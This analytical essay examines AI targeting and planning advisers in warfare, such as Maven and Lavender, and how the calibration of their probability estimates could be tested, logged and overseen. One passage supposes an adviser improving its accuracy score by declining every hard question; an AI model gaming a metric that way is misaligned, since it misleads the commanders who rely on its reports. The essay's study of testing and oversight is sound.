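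Another Israeli tool used a coloured light that obscured the threshold for proposing a strike. According to the NZ Herald, a soldier described software that estimated how many people remained in an area from the number of mobile phones there. It showed a green light for a building when estimated occupancy was 25 percent or less, which was low enough to propose a strike to a commander. The soldier objected that the method missed children without phones and people whose phones were off. If only half of those present had a working phone, an estimate of 25 percent would mean that actual occupancy was 50 percent. In a building with 80 residents, 40 people would be present instead of the estimated 20.

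### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, which the United States and NATO both use, combines data from many sources and uses AI to help identify targets. Military Strategy Magazine reports that NATO tested its version extensively before declaring it fully operational in August 2026, and that about 550 people used the system in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. This suggests that headquarters staff can work with Maven, but it does not show how often the system identifies targets correctly or whether its confidence scores match its accuracy.

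US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war with Iran. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. They do not report what scores it displayed, what level of confidence officers required or who set that level.

Before the war, a US Army corps with 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. If both groups handled the same number of targets in the same time, human work per target fell by 99 percent. Some of the work saved was probably routine searching and copying, but some of it may have given people a chance to notice mistakes.

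On 16 September 2026 witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, because AI also shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but nobody from the Defense Department. The witnesses' warning fits the Patriot case, in which the crew approved the shot but had little time or information to question the classification.

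Counting the recommendations that officers reject would not show whether their approval amounts to control. Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. An officer who rejects 100 at random will stop about ten of the wrong strikes and block about 90 correct ones. An officer who rejects 100 after careful checks might stop 80 wrong strikes and block only 20 correct ones. Both officers reject 10 percent, so investigators need to know which recommendations were right to tell them apart.

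The developers of these tools may not have that information either. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported in March 2026 that US planners in the Middle East were using models from Anthropic. A company official said Anthropic's main worry was that it had not validated the model for compiling target lists. The company also could not see how the military used its tools, and learned only afterwards that the military had used them to help plan the January raid into Venezuela. A former senior military official said the rush to deploy AI may explain why the Pentagon had not set up monitoring of AI's effects on users.

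### The strike on the school in Minab

News coverage has linked the debate over AI targeting to a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The accounts cited here report no inquiry finding on whether AI played a part in the strike. They also do not establish whether an AI system selected the site, what it displayed, what confidence level applied, or who approved the attack.

Maven's wide use in the war does not show that it selected the school. A system can store a target that a person entered years earlier, or pass on an old record without assessing it. If an analyst wrongly listed the site, better calibration of the AI's scores might not have helped. The case would resemble the Patriot losses if the AI produced the error and officers lacked time to check it. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about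 AI targeting and protecting civilians. The answers could matter as much as an account of the final approval, because the mistake may have happened much earlier.

### What the combat record leaves out

Most inquiries cover only cases that went wrong. Patriot is a partial exception, because the engagements in Iraq give a count of correct and incorrect shots. But the count leaves out false alarms that crews correctly ignored, so it can't show how often they caught the software's mistakes. For example, if crews accepted two false classifications, two aircraft would have been lost whether the crews had rejected 20 others, catching 91 percent of the mistakes, or none.

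Rejected options are also harder to check. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* objects that reporting on Israeli strikes left out many proposals that commanders cancelled or suspended. A fair assessment of the commanders' judgment would include them. But if an officer decides against striking a person with a score of 65, nobody may learn whether that person was a militant. A force that investigates only the people it attacks can discover that its cut-off score is too low, but it will struggle to learn whether it is too high.

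To measure calibration, investigators would need a record of every case showing the score displayed, the cut-off in use, the officer's decision and the best later evidence of who or what the target was. The accounts of Lavender and Maven do not provide such a record. Aegis recorded what its consoles displayed, which helped investigators reconstruct the crew's mistakes, but neither the system nor the crew gave a probability that investigators could compare with the outcome.

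Even a complete log of this kind would not show whether an AI adviser can predict the success of an operation. Suppose a staff plans to stop rocket fire from a valley by attacking 100 suspected launchers. The software identified 90 of them correctly, and bombs destroy 80 of those. If the enemy has 300 launchers, the rocket fire may still continue. A score of 90 percent for each target does not account for the launchers the software missed, how quickly the enemy will replace its losses or whether it will keep fighting.

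## Standards for testing and communicating an AI adviser's probabilities

Existing rules only partly cover an AI adviser that gives a commander odds. Intelligence standards set out how analysts should express a probability, and weapons policy covers how armed forces should test machines that can fire. Neither requires anyone to measure whether stated odds match what happens.

### Official probability scales

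American and British intelligence analysts each have a list of seven approved terms for expressing probability. The American list is in ODNI's directive, and the British list, called the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5 percent | Remote chance | up to 5 percent |
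| Very unlikely | 5–20 percent | Highly unlikely | 10–20 percent |
| Unlikely | 20–45 percent | Unlikely | 25–35 percent |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55 percent | Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50 percent |
| Likely | 55–80 percent | Likely or probable | 55–75 percent |
| Very likely | 80–95 percent | Highly likely | 80–90 percent |
| Almost certain | 95–99 percent | Almost certain | 95 to just under 100 percent |

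NATO's 2016 doctrine on intelligence procedures has only five terms: highly unlikely (below 10 percent), unlikely (10 to 40), even chance (40 to 60), likely (60 to 90) and highly likely (above 90). An 85 percent estimate is therefore "very likely" in American usage and "likely" in NATO's. An American officer who reads NATO's "likely" by the American scale will think the chance is between 55 and 80 percent.

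British analysts express probabilities in words because most of their judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent could look too precise.

Both countries ask analysts to supplement a probability term with an explanation. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, their methods and how complex or changeable the subject is. Beside the rating, they explain the remaining doubt and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. Under the American directive, analysts should name indicators that would change a judgment and explain how the judgment differs from earlier ones.

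Neither standard calls for agencies to score their forecasts. Under the American directive, clear wording "permits assessment for accuracy", and every agency must review its reports. But *The ODNI Rating Scale* (Van Gelder, 2019) describes a form on which reviewers rate most standards from poor to excellent, and the standard on accuracy as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". Those labels suggest that reviewers judge how plainly an analyst made a forecast, not whether it came true.

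Analysts may also ignore the scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage used it. The analyst proposes four broader bands, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. But most of the American bands are already 10 to 25 points wide, and broader ones would make it harder to tell whether a plan meets a threshold.

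### Rules for weapons and for software that advises

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. As of March 2026, the current version dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Officials must watch for changes in a weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing. Many autonomous weapons also need a new senior review if their algorithms, missions or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

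These rules would be useful for an AI adviser, but the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover software that rates plans for a commander.

The directive may have changed since then, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, including shorter testing and less room for human judgment.

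The memorandum also required defence and intelligence officials to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI. It defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". An adviser could meet that definition and still be badly calibrated, unless calibration is one of the requirements.

Critics disagree about what the directive should cover. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it should include software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They propose making one named person accountable for each engagement that involves such software, keeping logs that auditors can read, and requiring legal reviews. In their example, the software shows a confidence level beside every target. Their proposals would produce much of the record needed to check those confidence levels, but do not include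 a calibration score.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would extend the directive to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive would still not cover an AI adviser that leaves the decision to a commander. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions over a complete rewrite.

Congress may add its own rules. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could reveal dangerous faults, but without a count of successes it could not show whether an AI adviser's probabilities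 are well calibrated. The bill would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two thirds.

The Pentagon has separate rules for combat models. Its instruction 5000.61 defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use. A staff could satisfy that definition by checking how fast simulated units move, without comparing the model's estimated odds of victory with real results.

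The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support as well as weapons. States that endorse it should test military AI throughout its life and train users in ways that reduce automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and does not specify a measure of calibration.

United Nations officials have focused on whether people will still make the decisions. *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making". Keeping a commander in charge would address that worry, but the commander could still launch a bad attack because the adviser gave a probability of 90 percent when the true chance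 was 60 percent.

### What a forecast record would contain

A standard for AI advisers would have to specify what the software records each time it gives a probability. An adequate entry for a river crossing might contain the following.

- **Event and deadline:** the battalion holds both ends of the bridge by 0600 on 14 May and still holds them at 1800.
- **Estimate:** 65 percent for the third version of the plan, logged at 2110 on 12 May, with the version of the AI model.
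- **Base rate:** 22 of 40 comparable crossings in exercises succeeded, or 55 percent.
- **Range and reason:** 55 to 72 percent across three combat models, which differ mainly over how fast the engineers can work.
- **Evidence that would change the estimate:** 35 percent if drones find enemy tanks within ten kilometres, and 75 percent if a full search finds none.

Parts of this entry apply existing rules to a new kind of source. ODNI asks human analysts for the timing and nature of an outcome and for indicators that would change a judgment. The range and the reason for it resemble the British confidence statement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose the logging. The base rate and the time stamp are inferences from research on forecasting. Nobody can tell whether the adviser adds anything without a base rate for comparison, and hindsight can alter a forecast that has no time stamp.

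The last line also lets a staff check whether the numbers agree with each other. If *q* is the chance that the tanks are there, then

$$65 = 35q + 75(1 - q)$$

which gives *q* = 25 percent. If the intelligence section thinks the tanks are as likely as not to be there, the adviser's own figures imply a 55 percent chance of success instead of 65. Somebody should settle that difference before the commander sees either number.

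The evidence also favours separate scores for each type of mission. Suppose an adviser rates 50 river crossings and 50 raids at 70 percent, and 25 of the crossings and 45 of the raids succeed. The adviser looks perfectly calibrated overall, but a commander who requires at least a two-thirds chance of success would launch every crossing, and half would fail.

Directive 3000.09 already requires retesting weapons after each update, and the same logic applies to AI advisers. A staff can begin by giving the new model the old briefings and comparing its estimates with the known results. This test is fair only if the model did not learn those results in training. The staff should also run new exercises, because people may have edited the old briefings after learning what happened.

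Finally, the adviser needs a way to decline to give a number, which it might use when nobody has defined success, an essential report is missing, or no past cases are comparable. The entry should then state what is missing and give the base rate if there is one, since the commander still has to decide. But an adviser could improve its score by declining every hard question. Suppose it answers 40 easy questions out of 100, with a Brier score of 0.10, and declines the rest. If the staff scores the other 60 at a base rate of 50 percent, the overall score is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.19. A standard should require the score on answered questions, the overall score, and the share of questions declined. ODNI similarly tells human analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to lower the risk of being wrong.

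### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a staff wants to check whether plans rated at 90 percent succeed 90 percent of the time. It chooses a test that wrongly accuses a calibrated adviser no more than 5 percent of the time and catches a bad one 80 percent of the time. If the bad adviser's plans succeed with probability *p*, the usual approximation for the number of cases is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{0.9 - p}\right)^2$$

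The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent limit on false accusations and the 0.842 from the 80 percent chance of catching a bad adviser.

| True success rate of plans rated at 90 percent | Comparable cases needed |
|---|---|
| 85 percent | about 250 |
| 80 percent | about 70 |
| 70 percent | about 20 |
| 60 percent | about 10 |

These are slight underestimates, because failures come in whole numbers. An exact calculation gives 78 cases if the true rate is 80 percent and 13 if it is 60 percent. In the 13-case test, the staff would reject the adviser's claim if four or more plans failed.

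The number of test cases needed depends on the decision. A commander who attacks whenever the chance exceeds two thirds would attack at either 80 or 90 percent, so the difference hardly matters. The 13-case test may be enough for that commander, because it is good at detecting an adviser whose true rate is 60 percent. A commander who requires at least an 85 percent chance needs the longer test.

A short test will often miss smaller errors. If an adviser gives plans a 90 percent chance of success but only 80 percent of them succeed, it would still pass the 13-case test about three times in four. Anyone who reports that an adviser passed should therefore also report how large an error the test could have caught.

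Only plans that the adviser rates near 90 percent count towards this test. If one operation in five gets that rating, a force needs 350 operations to collect 70 cases. At two operations a week, that would take more than three years. If the vendor replaced the model every three months, each version would be tested on only about five such plans. The need for a long record conflicts with NSPM-11, which calls for quick adoption of the newest models from several vendors. A force can still adopt them quickly, but it will know less about how far to trust each one's probabilities.

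Operations in one war also share an enemy, and often ground and weather, so their outcomes can be correlated. By the formula for the effective number of wargames, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the requirement from 70 cases to about 230. With a correlation of 0.05, no number of cases from the same war would be enough, because they could never be worth more than 20 independent cases.

A staff can check an adviser's calibration sooner by pooling all its forecasts. Suppose an adviser gives 40 independent operations an average success probability of 70 percent. About 28 should succeed. If the adviser is calibrated, the chance of 20 or fewer successes is less than 1 percent. This check misses errors that cancel out, as in the example of crossings and raids.

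### Plans that nobody carried out

Commanders see the outcomes only of the plans they choose. If a commander rejects every plan that the adviser gives less than a 60 percent chance of success, nobody learns whether the plans it rated at 40 percent would have succeeded 40 percent of the time. If the adviser is much too pessimistic about some kind of attack, commanders might never try it and so never discover the error.

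An adviser can also look better calibrated than it is when it is tested only on plans that were carried out. Suppose it gives each of 100 plans a 90 percent chance of success, but only 70 would succeed. The commander's staff rejects 20 of the 30 bad plans, along with five of the good ones. Of the 75 plans carried out, 65 succeed. That is a success rate of 87 percent, so the adviser seems well calibrated.

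The staff's judgment produced most of that result. If the commander takes the record as proof that the adviser no longer needs checking, the success rate will fall to 70 percent. The commander would see this danger in a log that included the rejected plans and the reasons for rejecting them, although the log could not show what those plans would have achieved.

Staffs also improve plans after seeing the rating. If the adviser gives a river crossing a 50 percent chance of success and the staff then adds a second bridge, a successful crossing is only weak evidence of whether the original rating was accurate. The adviser should rate the final version of the plan, and the staff should score only that rating.

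### Exercises and short-term questions

Exercises can supply some of the missing outcomes. A training centre could randomly choose some plans that commanders rejected and have units carry them out against an opposing force. No official proposal includes this, but several would provide a place to do it. NSPM-11 calls for an AI test range. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest realistic simulated ranges for testing advisers under time pressure, and CSIS wants to use the training and exercise system to learn how autonomous systems behave.

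Exercises cannot reproduce fear, or an enemy who is fighting to survive, so a staff has to decide how much weight to give them. Suppose that in exercises 45 of 60 plans rated at 90 percent succeeded, and that only three of the first eight did in war. If the staff counts the whole exercise record as worth 12 wartime cases, the combined success rate is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 12 + 3}{12 + 8} = 60 \text{ percent}$$

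If the staff counts every exercise as equal to a real operation, the rate is 48 out of 68, or 71 percent. With a two-thirds threshold for attacking, the decision depends on how much weight the staff gives to exercises. The staff should therefore choose that weight before it sees the wartime results.

Short-term questions provide more cases. An adviser could estimate every day whether a fuel convoy will arrive by 1800, whether a bridge will still be open tomorrow, or whether an enemy reserve will move within 24 hours. If it answers ten such questions a day and assigns a probability of about 90 percent to a fifth of them, it will have 70 cases at that level after five weeks. Many of these events also do not depend on which plan the commander adopts, so fewer outcomes go unseen.

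An adviser that answers these questions well may still judge a whole plan poorly. A forecaster can be calibrated on one type of question and not on another, as Kelly and Mandel found with Canadian analysts. But the questions do test the inputs to a win probability, so if the adviser is badly overconfident about convoys and bridges, a commander has good reason to distrust its odds for an operation that depends on both.

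### Whether calibration applies to plans

Pfaff, a researcher at the US Army War College, doubts in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) that this approach suits military planning. He accepts calibration and validation for software that identifies vehicles, because people can check its answers. He thinks these methods help least with plans and with predictions of what an enemy intends. Nobody can know in advance whether such a prediction is true, and people may still dispute it afterwards. A plan's success or failure also doesn't show whether it was the best one available or rested on good reasoning.

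Pfaff borrows Kay and King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have no such answer. He would judge the people and machines together by their "fit" with their surroundings, meaning whether they notice what matters, explain it plausibly, and revise their views when events go against them.

His point about failed plans is correct, but it concerns which plan to choose, not how likely the plan is to succeed. The best plan available may have only a 30 percent chance of success, as with Chamberlain's charge at Gettysburg. An adviser that rated such a plan at 30 percent was right to recommend it while doubting it would succeed, and a calibration score over many such plans would reflect that.

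Forecasts about the future can be scored once the outcome is known, as weather forecasts have been for decades. Whether a battalion held a bridge at 1800, for example, is known by the next morning. Forecasts of enemy intent are harder to score, since a general's intentions may never come to light. A staff can often ask instead about visible behaviour, such as whether the reserve brigade will cross the river by Friday.

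Pfaff's own method would benefit from the same records. He wants commanders to notice when their shared understanding begins to diverge from events, and one of the best ways to do that is to log what they and the adviser expected beside what happened. His objection is stronger for a plan unlike anything in the record, because calibration on ordinary attacks offers little guidance there. No score can measure whether the operation has the right goal.

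He also argues, citing work by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Better calibration could therefore make users less attentive, and so could a standard that certified AI advisers without continuing to check the people who use them. CSET recommends examinations for people who operate such systems in lethal operations, and regular certification of the units that use them.

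### Enemies who adapt

An enemy who learns which plans the adviser favours can prepare for them, and the adviser's past success rates will then no longer hold. This is a reason to give recent cases more weight and to test against opponents who know how the adviser works. Directive 3000.09 already calls for adaptive opponents in weapons tests. For an adviser, testers could show the adviser's ratings to the opposing force in half of the exercises, chosen at random. If plans rated at 80 percent succeed 78 percent of the time when the ratings stay secret and 50 percent when the opposing force sees them, the commander can expect a leak to lower the success rate of such plans by about 28 percentage points.

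The result of testing an adviser against an opposing force would depend on how clever that force was, and a real enemy might find a trick that the force missed. Such a test is therefore better at exposing a weak adviser than at certifying a strong one.

### Secrecy and speed

Armed forces can score an adviser's forecasts without publishing the results. They have good reasons for secrecy, because a published score for each type of mission would show an enemy where the adviser is weakest. A force can keep the forecasts and outcomes on a classified network and calculate the scores there. The Canadian audit of government forecasts shows that an agency can also release overall results without releasing the intelligence. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to outside checking and to combining records among allies than it is to scoring. Mackiewicz proposes independent boards to investigate every AI-related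 failure. Their members would need access to the classified log, including the successes.

Officers have little time to fill in forms during fast operations, but the software can log each estimate, the time and the model version when it displays the estimate. Somebody must still record the outcomes afterwards. At two minutes each, 30 forecasts a day would take an hour, which is a real burden on a tired staff. It will take much longer if nobody defined the events properly and officers have to argue about what counted as success.

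Staff should log an outcome as unknown when it can't be established, for example because the unit moved on or the witnesses died. If they leave these cases out and most were failures, the adviser will look better than it is. Suppose an adviser gave each of 50 plans an 80 percent chance of success, and 32 of the 40 plans with known outcomes succeeded. The success rate among those 40 is 80 percent, but the rate for all 50 could be anywhere from 64 to 84 percent.

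### Preset thresholds and case-by-case judgment

The shortage of time also affects who decides how high a probability must be to act on. White wants commanders to set confidence levels before the fighting starts, and also to stress-test the algorithms and add automatic circuit-breakers that stop the system. CSET similarly recommends that commanders specify when, where and in what context forces may use an AI adviser, and that forces prepare to change the settings as conditions and risk tolerance change.

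A preset threshold has clear advantages when a crew has a minute to act, as Patriot crews did in 2003. The commander can discuss it with lawyers and analysts beforehand. It is also harder to lower quietly under pressure for more attacks, and investigators can see from it what the commander was prepared to accept.

A preset threshold, such as a colour code on a screen, suits only one set of stakes. Setting a separate threshold for each type of operation helps, but stakes also vary within each type. A river crossing that normally needs a 75 percent chance of success might be worth trying at 50 percent if an isolated unit will otherwise surrender by morning.

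Case-by-case judgment can take account of the isolated unit, but fatigue, wishful thinking and deference to the machine can distort it. Auditors also have no clear rule to check unless the commander writes down the stakes. It suits most decisions about whole operations, where a staff usually has hours to plan and few past cases resemble the one at hand. Preset thresholds suit frequent, urgent decisions of one kind, for which testers can collect a long record.

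White warns that a crisis could run out of control when opposing automatic systems react to each other. If each side's software acts once its estimated probability of an attack reaches 90 percent, one side's precautions could push the other's estimate past that threshold. Each side might have considered its threshold prudent after testing its system alone.

A circuit-breaker rule can limit the damage when an adviser's accuracy collapses. Suppose a force suspends the adviser after two failures in a row among plans it rated 90 percent likely to succeed. If the adviser is calibrated and the outcomes are independent, this will happen after 110 such plans on average. If the true success rate has dropped to 60 percent, it will happen after about nine. The rule will sometimes suspend a sound adviser in the middle of a battle. Over 50 such plans, the chance is a little more than a third. The commander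 therefore needs a planning method that works without the adviser, and the staff needs to practise it.
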